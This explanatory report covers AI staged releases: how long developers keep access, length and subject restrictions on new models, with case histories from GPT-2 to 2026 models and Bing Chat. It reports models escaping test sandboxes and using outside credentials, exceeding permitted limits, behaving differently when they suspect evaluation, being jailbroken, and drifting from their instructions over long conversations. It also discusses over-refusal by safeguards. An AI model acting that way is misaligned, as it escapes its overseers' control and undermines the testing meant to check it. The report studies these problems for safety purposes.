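# How long AI safety restrictions should hold before they are relaxed

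## What is a staged release, and what gets restricted?

In a staged release, a company makes an AI model available in steps, to more people or with fewer restrictions at each step. It might open a new model to twenty partner organisations first and to everyone else a few weeks later. Or it might open the model to everyone on the first day but cap the length of conversations, then raise the cap once it has seen how people use the model. The waiting period is the time between imposing a restriction and loosening it.

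The best-known early case is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, reviewed five years of release decisions and reported that developers intend to use the time between stages to watch for malicious use and research possible harms. She found no standard length for this period, but estimated that substantial research on how a system affects people takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the mitigations that developers must consider under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI now include phased access, in which registered users get access first and the developer widens it after monitoring has gone well.

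### Where the model runs

The restrictions a developer can impose depend on where the model runs. A language model is a large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, learned in training. With a hosted model, the file stays on the provider's servers, and users send requests through a website or an API, which lets other software use the model. The provider can log, limit or refuse each request, and can close accounts. With open weights, the developer publishes the file for download, and anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, alter it and pass it on.

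Solaiman arranges these options on a scale from fully closed, through hosted access and APIs, to downloadable and fully open. She gives staged release its own place on the scale, though it is easier to think of it as moving along the scale. For example, an interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) described releasing research papers first, then an API, then the weights.

A safeguard is a measure that prevents or detects harmful use. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a model it released in stages that summer, describes several safeguards that work in sequence. OpenAI trained the model to refuse prohibited requests. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories, check the output as the model produces it. If a classifier flags a possible violation in a higher-risk case, generation may pause while a larger reasoning model reviews the conversation,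 and the system withholds the answer if it breaks the rules. A flag can also trigger a review of the whole account, because a pattern across many conversations distinguishes an attacker from a security professional better than a single message does.

Safeguards and restrictions overlap. A filter that blocks every request about hacking is a safeguard, but it is also a restriction because it blocks requests from legitimate users. The usual reason for making such a restriction temporary is that the developer hopes to replace it with a more precise safeguard, or to gather enough evidence that the existing safeguards work.

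### What developers limit

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) lists twenty measures for controlling a model that turns out to be dangerous after launch. Most of them would work equally well as restrictions at launch, and they can be grouped fairly easily by what they limit.

The simplest restriction limits who may use the model. A developer can block particular users or allow only those on an approved list. On 30 September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

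Developers can also limit the length of a conversation, an input or a task. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are pieces of words. Text outside the window has no effect on the answer, so a model with a smaller window loses track of long documents and conversations. A turn limit caps the number of exchanges in one conversation, each consisting of a user message and its reply. Microsoft put one on its Bing chatbot in 2023. O'Brien and colleagues think that resetting a session after a set number of prompts might have much the same effect as shrinking the window, since the model loses what came earlier in both cases. For agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, a developer can cap requests per hour or stop the model from assigning itself new sub-goals.

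A developer can also release a model to everyone but restrict certain subjects or tools. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 after blocking it from cybersecurity tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Limits Release Of New Model Under Pressure From US*. The company's Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, and Anthropic kept it for approved organisations. A developer can likewise limit a model's tools, for example by stopping it from browsing the web or calling other software.

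A developer can also restrict a model's weights, letting people use the model without downloading it. Stability AI began this way with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, offering hosted access before it released the weights. Solaiman notes that the weights leaked 12 days later, which ended the restriction whether or not the company was ready.

Some limits come from a shortage of computing power rather than a safety concern. When OpenAI announced that it was limiting GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, it also said that a very fast version of the model, running on hardware from the chip company Cerebras, would go to a limited number of customers at first while it built up capacity. Long inputs and high request caps also use computing power, so a user who runs into a cap often can't tell whether it exists for safety or capacity reasons. The difference matters when estimating how long safety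 restrictions last, because a capacity limit ends when more servers arrive, regardless of safety testing.

### Testing before launch and waiting after it

Red teaming is adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to make a system behave harmfully so that the developer can fix the faults. For example, Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) report in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* that red teamers tested GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations. They found that it sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which no one had intended. The testing window is the time a tester has access to a model before a release decision.

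The testing window comes before a model's first limited release, and the waiting period runs from that release to the public launch. People often confuse the two because both are delays that developers justify as time for safety work. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 before 26 June 2026, when it opened the model to about 20 partners at the US government's request. The public launch followed about two weeks later, as Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reported in July. An executive order from earlier that June invites developers to give the government a model for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners. Those 30 days are a testing window and have no direct bearing on how long a restriction should last afterwards.

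Before launch, testers can examine versions of the model that the public will never see. A version without safeguards gives the developer some idea of what an attacker could get out of the model if the safeguards failed, although Ahmad and colleagues warn that very early versions are hard to use and may not show everything the finished model can do. Any faults found at this stage have also not yet hurt users. But the tested system differs from the released product and may lack its account monitoring and enforcement, so only a test after launch covers the whole system.

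O'Brien and colleagues give further reasons why testing before launch will miss problems. The range of possible uses is too broad for any team to cover. Some dangers appear only after release, when a model interacts with other software and with people who have bad intentions. Some harms take time to develop. Users and researchers also find ways to get more out of a model after launch, for instance by connecting it to new tools, so it may become more capable than it was when tested. Their remaining worry, that a model might recognise a test and behave well during it, was mostly speculation in 2023. In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reported that models distinguishing test settings from real use had become more common, and that this had made testing before deployment less reliable.

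Real use fills some of these gaps. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) gives the example of a language model that is unexpectedly convincing at medical advice, an ability nobody had intended or checked. A waiting period can also reveal false refusals, which are legitimate requests that a safeguard blocks. Red teamers can easily miss these because they spend their time on requests that the safeguard should block. OpenAI said one purpose of the GPT-5.6 preview was to learn whether legitimate users could still get normal work done.

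A waiting period yields evidence only about what the restriction lets through. Twenty vetted partners will report plenty of false refusals, but they are unlikely to include anyone who wants to misuse the model. If the developer ends every conversation after five turns, users can't show how the chatbot behaves in the fiftieth. A month without incidents under a restriction is therefore weak evidence that it would be safe to lift it. To learn about the risk itself, a developer has to let some testers past the restriction while it still holds for everyone else. OpenAI said its outside experts would continue red teaming throughout the preview, which is a step in that direction.

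### Why reversibility matters

A developer that loosens a limit on a hosted model can tighten it again. O'Brien and colleagues give a hypothetical example. After a long safe period, a company raises the number of prompts users may send per hour, and people discover that agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run continuously. Journalists then find that somebody is using those agents to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old cap for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, identifies the culprits, and raises the cap again several months later.

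Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in stages in the summer of 2026. It had switched off both for all users after a US government export-control order of 12 June. Two weeks later, the government let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted US organisations. By early July, after Anthropic had added certain safeguards, the government had also lifted the controls on Fable 5.

None of this is possible with open weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call such releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. The developer also can't monitor how people use the model, and a corrected version reaches only those who choose to install it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that users can remove a released model's safeguards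 relatively easily. It says the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove is filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which has to be done before the model is trained. Tse and colleagues note, however, that the largest models take so much computing power and expertise to run and modify that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced actors.

Suppose a developer loosens a limit too early, and the mistake does a fixed amount of harm each day. If the model is hosted and someone notices and restores the limit after five days, the mistake does five days of harm. If the developer has published the weights and people keep using the model for 500 days, it does a hundred times as much. (The numbers are made up, and only the ratio matters.) So it makes sense to want far more evidence before publishing weights than before raising a cap on a hosted model, and to do the hosted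 stage first. Gipiškis and colleagues describe the same order, in which the developer gives access through an API while it looks for dangerous capabilities, then publishes the model if it is confident that little systemic risk remains.

Being able to tighten restrictions on a hosted model later is less useful than it seems, because the developer has to notice the problem first and can't undo answers the model has already given. Tightening also gets harder with time, as customers build products on the capabilities they have. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many people had come to depend on either. A company that wants to withdraw a capability after a year will face objections from customers that rely on it, such as hospitals and power companies.

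### What one more day buys

An extra day of restriction can do good in two ways. It can prevent some harm that day, and it can give people time to find and fix faults that would have caused harm later. Against this stands whatever legitimate users would have done with the capability. Write *h* for the harm that one more day prevents directly, *f* for the later harm that people avoid because of what they find and fix on that day, and *c* for what legitimate users lose. All three are averages over what might happen. Another day is worth having as long as

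*h* + *f* > *c*.

Nobody can measure these quantities very precisely, but writing them down shows that the first term does not shrink by itself, which people often overlook. A model that would help a criminal on the first day will help him just as much on the hundredth, unless somebody has improved the safeguards or fixed whatever he was going to attack. If nothing has changed by the time the restriction is lifted, the restriction will only have delayed the harm. The case for a temporary restriction therefore rests mostly on *f*, and a developer that imposes one without doing any testing has little reason to expect a better outcome from lifting it after three months than after one.

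The first term can also fall for reasons outside the developer's control. Gipiškis and colleagues note that if another company releases an equally capable model without the restriction, malicious actors can use that model instead. Legitimate users can switch too, so *c* falls along with *h*, though perhaps not by the same amount.

What goes into *c* depends on the restriction. Withholding the weights of a model that people can already use online doesn't affect most of them, but it shuts out safety researchers who need to study the model's internals and organisations whose data must stay on their own premises. Keeping the whole model from the public does more harm. OpenAI complained that the GPT-5.6 preview "keeps the best tools from users", and it included cyber defenders among those users. If a defender would have used those two weeks to find and fix a vulnerability that an attacker finds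 first, the restriction has caused harm of its own, which belongs in *c*.

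## How long have developers kept restrictions in place?

Restrictions on AI models have lasted from 12 days to about nine months before the developer loosened them or lost control of the model. GPT-2 was the first well-known case and the longest, and OpenAI documented in unusual detail what it did during that time.

### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, and the larger ones generally wrote more coherent text. The company worried that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, so in February 2019 it released only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. It released the 355-million version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains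 that OpenAI meant to learn from each release before deciding about the next, and to give researchers and the public time to adapt.

Four outside organisations studied the model during those months. Cornell University looked at whether readers believed its output, and a centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied its biases. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after further training on a specialist subject. OpenAI gave each partner either the model itself, under a legal agreement, or a secure interface for generating samples, and found that agreeing terms took extensive negotiation.

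Cornell researchers Kreps and McCain had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, then picked the three or four most readable results out of every 20. Readers found the samples from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. The figure for the two larger versions was around 75%, statistically similar to that for real Times articles. When Kreps and McCain repeated the work without picking samples by hand, the gap in credibility between the two largest versions was smaller than the gap between the 355-million and 774-million versions. This mattered for the last release decision because, once the 774-million version was public, withholding the largest one kept relatively little from a would-be propagandist.

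Some other findings were less comforting. The Middlebury group trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the model learned the nuances of each ideology fairly quickly. The extra training also made an existing detector much worse at recognising the output. OpenAI's first detector, a simple classifier from May, identified text from the smallest version with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with only 74%, where guessing would score 50%. By November the company had a better detector, which was about 95% accurate on the largest version, and it published the code.

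OpenAI also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but no direct misuse. The discussion had declined by mid-May, and most of it came from people who seemed to understand little about machine learning and had probably heard of the model through the press. Solaiman and colleagues admit that this monitoring would miss a government or a sophisticated criminal group.

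The company said it released the largest version because it had seen little evidence of misuse and plenty of useful applications, such as writing aids and code completion, and had learned something about the risks from its partners. Withholding the model was also becoming less effective. According to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI in August 2019, OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model. Two graduate students at Brown University with no background in language modelling replicated it that same month and published their version. A substitute was therefore available for the last three months of the waiting period, so withholding the model during that time probably prevented very little.

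The nine months without visible misuse could mean that staging worked or that GPT-2 was never dangerous, and we can't tell which from anything OpenAI collected. The waiting period clearly did produce the detector, the research on readers, and a template for sharing an unreleased model with outsiders.

### Leaks, products and a postponed release

Solaiman recounts that Stability AI's staged release of Stable Diffusion in 2022 ended early when the weights leaked 12 days into the hosted stage. If a developer shares weights with selected people, any one of them can end the waiting period early by passing on a copy.

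Most large companies avoided this problem by keeping their strongest models on their own servers. Staging then came to mean widening access to a hosted product, which gives a developer much more control over the pace. OpenAI, for instance, moved its image generator DALL·E 2 from a hosted interface to an API after seven months.

OpenAI resumed publishing large language model weights in 2025, after postponing the release for safety reasons. On 11 July its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a launch planned for the following week would wait for more safety tests and a review of high-risk areas, because nobody can take weights back once they are out. He did not say how long this would take. The models came out 25 days later, on 5 August. The public had no version of them in the meantime, so the delay extended testing before release and was not a waiting period in the sense used here.

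### The restricted releases of 2026

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and limited it to the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that secure critical software. Two months later, on 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that when a user asks Fable 5 about certain risky subjects, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic tuned this safeguard conservatively so that it could release the model quickly, accepting that the safeguard would catch some harmless requests. It reported that the safeguard triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

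The public waited two or four months, depending on when one starts counting. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said that the company had planned wide access for February and spent an extra four months building safeguards, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026). The public never received Mythos Preview itself. Mythos 5 replaced it for the Glasswing partners, while everyone else got Fable 5, a safer version with more safeguards. OpenAI, by contrast, eventually published the same model it had withheld in 2019.

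The next loosening took about as long. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by 7 August, Anthropic had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false refusals. Anthropic still blocked dual-use subjects such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. 7 August was 59 days after launch, but a US government order had kept the model offline from 12 June to 1 July, so Anthropic had only about 40 days of public use to learn from.

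OpenAI took longer to release GPT-6 Astra. The company delayed it in early August after safety tests found critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). "Critical" is the top risk level in OpenAI's safety framework. On 1 September, Fried's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that a broad release was close but that only a limited group of testers would get the model's full power. The release began two days later. In an interview that day, transcribed in Owen's *OpenAI Is Now Rationing Capability by Tier* (2026), Altman attributed the delay to work on safety and security and said that users would have different tiers of cyber access.

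Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the shortest planned wait. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* explains that it went first to the governments and trusted partners in Google's Fairwind Program. Google unveiled it on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced general availability in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 13 October. The partner-only preview of GPT-5.6 that summer lasted about as long. The headline on Google's announcement said that Argon was now available for everyone, but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that people on the free tier still couldn't use it. That limit presumably has more to do with price and computing power than with safety, since paying for a subscription doesn't show that a user is trustworthy.

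### What developers have loosened since October

Argon was one of several models that became easier to use in the autumn. On 6 October, Anthropic let security professionals outside Glasswing apply to use its strongest models, including Mythos 5.1, with fewer blocks. In *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), Anthropic concedes that the safeguards on its public models block most cyber work, and says it made the change because defenders need the best tools to secure their systems.

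On 5 November, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model for security specialists that it had introduced in August, to every customer in Daybreak Red, its access tier for advanced security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers the same day and planned to give the rest access over the following weeks.

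Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. In early testing it blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If Fable 5.1 had kept the August setting for biology, the two cuts together would leave about 9% of the original biology blocks (0.15 × 0.60). Blocked biology questions now also go to the newer Opus 5, so a false refusal harms the user less than it did in June.

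Anthropic justified the November change by saying that the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The fall in blocks can't establish this, because a filter will block less if it gets better at telling students from attackers or if it simply becomes more lenient. Determining which happened would require data on how often each version stops the requests it should stop.

| Model | Restriction | Imposed | Loosened | Days between | Reason given, or what had changed |
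|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) | No public weights | February 2019 | November 2019 | About 270 | Little sign of misuse, useful applications, partners' research |
| Stable Diffusion | Hosted access only | 2022 | 2022 | 12 | The weights leaked |
| Claude Mythos class | Glasswing partners only | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | About 60 | New safeguards allowed a public version, Fable 5 |
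| Claude Fable 5 | Broad biology block | 9 June 2026 | 7 August 2026 | 59 | Too many false refusals |
| Claude Mythos class, fewer safeguards | Closed to most security professionals | April 2026 | 6 October 2026 | About 180 | Defenders need the strongest tools |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Testers, trusted partners and governments only | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 | Google had continued testing |
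| GPT-5.6 Cyber | Selected security customers only | 10 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 87 | A stronger cyber model launched the same day |
| Claude Fable line | Broad cybersecurity block | 9 June 2026 | 9 November 2026, in part | 153 | Anthropic says the new safeguards are equally robust |
| GPT-6 Astra | No advanced cyber functions for the public | 3 September 2026 | Still in place on 5 November | More than 63 | Selected customers can use GPT-6 Cyber |

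Half of the eight completed periods in the table lasted about two months or less. This understates how long restrictions last, because the second-to-last column only has figures for restrictions that have ended, and the most persistent ones are still in place. Astra's is one example. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, may become another, since the company pulled its release in late September over security worries (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*).

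How long a restriction lasts seems to depend more on the kind of restriction than on the company. Developers lifted limits on who may use a model at all within two weeks for Argon and two months for the Mythos class. Limits on hacking have lasted much longer, and no developer in the table has removed them for the general public. Anthropic has narrowed its cyber block, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have exempted more vetted people from theirs.

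### What the waiting achieved

In several of these cases, the developer used the waiting period to fix something. Anthropic spent its four months building the safeguards that made a public model possible, then used two more months after launch to remove most of the biology blocks. OpenAI had to address an incident from the summer, when its models escaped a test environment and broke into part of a major online code repository. OpenAI included a simulation of that incident in GPT-6 Cyber's training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. When OpenAI ran its cyber models without their usual safety instructions, GPT-5.6 Cyber exceeded its permitted limits in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

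Anthropic reports a similar improvement. It gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an enclosure meant to keep a program away from other systems. Most of the tasks were solvable only by escaping. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

These are large changes over a few months, but the companies ran the tests themselves. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being evaluated, which Anthropic says makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Some of the drop could therefore come from models behaving better when they suspect a test. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because Opus 5.5 scored 3.3% while voicing such suspicions less often.

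What Argon's 13 days achieved is less clear. Google kept testing throughout, but the results that Digital Trends lists from the period are about usefulness. For example, Google's engineers submitted over 35% more code written with AI agents and reversed nearly a third fewer changes. Two weeks is long enough to catch a filter that blocks ordinary work or a fault that shows up in the first few thousand conversations. It is at the very bottom of Solaiman's estimated range for how long research into a system's effects on people takes.

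### Is staging necessary at all?

There is a reasonable argument that a careful developer could often skip the stages. If a new model can do only slightly more than the models people already have, a criminal gains little from it, so a slow release would prevent little harm. If the developer also tests well for dangerous abilities, leaves a margin for what the tests miss, has safeguards that are hard to get around, and monitors use, a narrow release would find few problems that these measures wouldn't catch.

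I don't think many people would dispute the logic.

 The dispute is over whether the two suppositions hold.

The first assumption, that a new model is only a small step beyond the last, looks doubtful for cybersecurity, the area with the longest restrictions. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its immediate predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. On OpenAI's own test of whether a model can exploit a given flaw, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT-5.6 Cyber 32.1%. The assumption is much more plausible for an ordinary update that writes slightly better emails, but staging the release of such an update brings little benefit.

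The evidence doesn't support the second supposition either. Three days after Fable 5's public release, the US government imposed export controls on it because of a jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Anthropic then built a classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. So Anthropic had delayed its model for four months specifically to build safeguards, but still launched with a serious gap in them.

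That episode supports staging in general but counts against the particular stages Anthropic chose. The Glasswing partners had spent two months using Mythos Preview to secure software, and presumably had no reason to attack the filters of a public product that didn't exist yet. A short stage in which a few hundred outsiders tried to break Fable 5 itself would have had a better chance of finding the gap.

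A developer can also stage only the riskiest parts of a release. It could open the chat product to everyone immediately but delay two things: fine-tuning, which lets customers train the model further, and the software that turns the model into a capable agent. Most users would lose nothing, and the developer would still get its early warning. This works only for hosted models, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune the model and add agent software themselves.

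### Still no standard length

Staged releases still have no standard length, as Solaiman observed in 2023. The longest period in the table is more than 20 times the shortest, and two restrictions that Anthropic placed on the same model on the same day lasted 59 and 153 days.

Solaiman defined staged release as happening over a predetermined amount of time, but most of the recent cases don't fit that definition. Kanchwala's *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders* reports that when Google introduced Argon, it named the customers who would come next but confirmed no date for a general launch. Anthropic said in June that it would widen access to Mythos 5 "soon", but took until October. The company has since postponed the first stage of training for its next models from November 2026 to January 2027, and HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company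 may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

Developers have good reasons not to promise a date for relaxing a restriction, since they can't know in advance what testing will find. But customers have to plan around the restriction in the meantime. A biologist and a security engineer who both ran into Fable 5's blocks in June couldn't have known that one would wait two months for them to be relaxed and the other five months.

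## Why limit the length of conversations, and when can the limit be raised?

In February 2023, Microsoft capped conversations with its Bing chatbot at five turns. It raised the cap to six four days later, which was sooner than any developer in the table above loosened its restriction. By June, users could have 30 turns. Microsoft or its executives announced nearly every step, which makes Bing Chat the best-documented case of a length limit.

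### Bing Chat, February to June 2023

Bing Chat answered questions using web search results and OpenAI's then-unreleased GPT-4. Microsoft opened it to preview users in early February with no cap on conversations, and some long conversations went badly. *Bing Unbound* recounts that the chatbot told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he and his spouse did not love each other. In another exchange, it claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after the user identified himself as a journalist, according to Prakash's *Microsoft may limit how long people can talk to its ChatGPT-powered Bing* (2023).

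On 15 February, Microsoft's Bing team wrote in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or users could provoke it into replies with the wrong tone. The team suspected this happened because the model could lose track of which question it was answering in a very long session, and because it tended to copy the tone of the messages it received.

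Microsoft then capped Bing chats on Friday 17 February, a date confirmed by OnMSFT's *Microsoft caps Bing Chats at 50 per day and 5 per session* (2023). Users got five turns per session and 50 per day, and after the fifth turn they had to clear the conversation and start a new topic. Some news reports described the daily limit as 50 sessions, which would have allowed five times as many turns, but Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* clearly gives the limit in turns.

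Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft is Slowly Bringing Bing Chat Back* reported that users complained and Microsoft raised the limits the next Tuesday, to six turns per session and 60 per day. In Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, the Bing team said that many people had asked for longer chats so they could search more effectively and interact better with the chatbot. The team also admitted that it would not typically find such long and intricate sessions in internal testing.

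Microsoft made that admission after extensive testing. *The new Bing* (2023), Microsoft's account of its safety work, explains that Microsoft and OpenAI began exploring GPT-4's faults in late summer 2022. A team of experts then ran many rounds of red teaming on the Bing product itself. Preview users still found a serious fault within about a week, partly because a few of them talked to the chatbot for two hours at a stretch. Red teamers have little reason to hold such long conversations when they have many kinds of harm to cover.

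Microsoft then raised the limits in small steps. The daily limit rose to 100 turns on 24 February (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns*). A Microsoft executive confirmed a limit of eight turns per session on 4 March (Neowin, *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session*, 2023). Microsoft announced ten turns per session on 8 March (Digital Trends, *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits*, 2023) and 15 on 13 March (Neowin, *Bing Chat daily turn limits expand to 150*, 2023). The session limit rose to 20 turns on 25 March (Pureinfotech, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*, 2023) and finally to 30 on 1 June (Okemwa, *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30*, 2023).

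| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day | Days since the session cap last changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 | – |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 | 4 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 | – |
| 4 March | 8 | 100 | 11 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 | – |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 | 4 |
| 13 March | 15 | 150 | 5 |
| 25 March | 20 | 200 | 12 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 | 68 |

The session cap rose sixfold in 104 days, but most of the increase came early. It reached 20 turns after 36 days and stayed there for another 68. The largest single increases were 50%.

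Microsoft had by then introduced a fix for at least one of the two suspected causes. In the week it raised the cap to eight turns, it added a tagging system that helps the model distinguish the user's messages, the search results and its own earlier replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. Users could also choose a more precise or more creative tone. The cap reached and then passed 15 questions, the length at which the trouble had started, only after these changes.

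Microsoft treated the increase to 20 turns as a trial. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* reported that an executive said the company was testing the new limits over a weekend "to see how things go", so Microsoft could have gone back to 15. It kept the higher limits because everything seemed to work well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). The company gave no failure rates for any step. The executive who announced ten turns mentioned only "steady progress with quality of experience". Raising the cap after a fix makes sense, but outsiders could not check how well the fix worked at 20 turns, or whether 20 turns would have been fine in February.

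### How many conversations did the cap cut short?

When Microsoft announced the cap, it said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Because 50 messages is far more than five turns, we can't use the 1% figure to work out how many conversations a five-turn cap would have interrupted. A spokesperson gave Prakash a more useful figure, saying that 90% of conversations had fewer than 15 messages.

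Neither statement defines a message. If Microsoft counted both users' messages and the replies, each turn contains two messages, so a conversation of 50 messages has 25 turns and one with fewer than 15 messages has at most seven. About 10% of conversations would then have run to eight turns or more, and a five-turn cap would have cut short all of those plus any that ended at six or seven turns. If Microsoft counted only users' messages, about 10% of conversations ran to 15 turns or more, and the cap would have cut short those plus any that ended at six to 14 turns.

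Under both readings, the cap could have interrupted at least one conversation in ten, ten times the share Microsoft mentioned in its notice. The true figure is probably somewhat higher. If each turn is two messages, fitting a smooth curve through the two known points suggests that 13% to 18% of conversations reached six turns or more. The lower figure assumes that the share of conversations falls exponentially with length, and the higher one assumes a power law, which falls more slowly at great lengths. The estimate can't be more precise because it rests on two rounded numbers.

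The same curves suggest that a 20-turn cap would have interrupted fewer than 2% of conversations. Users had therefore regained most of the benefit by late March, which may partly explain why the next step took so much longer.

A user who reached the cap could start a new conversation, but without the earlier text. Tech Newsday reported that the short cap made the chatbot useless for technical work such as coding or formatting text, where each request builds on the last. The roughly 10% of users who reached the cap probably included a large share of the people doing this work.

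### Why length matters

A language model has no memory of a conversation apart from its text. For each new reply, the software feeds in the developer's instructions and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. A mistake in the second turn is therefore still in the input at the tenth. *Rhea* (2025), which proposes a different way of handling conversation history, reports that early factual errors carry forward in this way. A partial concession to a harmful request can carry forward too, since the conversation then contains an example of the model complying.

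The developer's instructions also lose influence as a conversation grows. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier piece of text affects the next word, and the instructions, which usually come at the beginning, make up a smaller and smaller share of that text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation.

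*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) tested giving the instructions extra attention as the text gets longer. Models followed their instructions better, but they also became more likely to repeat them in their replies, and a constant boost of the same average size worked just as well. Training on longer conversations looks more promising. *DIAL* (2026) describes a method for making a model follow an instruction more or less strongly. The ordinary version scored 0.75 by the tenth turn, while a version trained on examples that included earlier turns stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout.

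There are also too many possible long conversations to test them all. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) generated two alternative messages at every step, whether it was the user's or the model's turn. After 11 steps there were 2¹¹, or 2,048, possible conversations, and they could examine all of them. At 101 steps there would be 2¹⁰¹, about 2.5 × 10³⁰, so they had to sample. Real users can choose from far more than two messages at each step.

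### What tests at different lengths have found

Salmani and Lewis gave three fairly small open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google two harmful requests, one about medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who wouldn't give up. A separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe. Between 85% and 100% of first replies were safe. By the sixth reply the range was 38% to 61%, and by the 51st it was 15% to 44%.

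For every combination of model and request, between two-thirds and three-quarters of the total decline happened by the sixth reply. If a commercial chatbot behaved the same way, Bing's original cap would have done little against a determined attacker, even if it worked well against conversations that went strange after 15 questions. However, the experiment covered only two requests and relied on one automated judge, and larger hosted models have additional safeguards. The experiment still shows that a model can pass a test on single messages and fail badly a few turns later.

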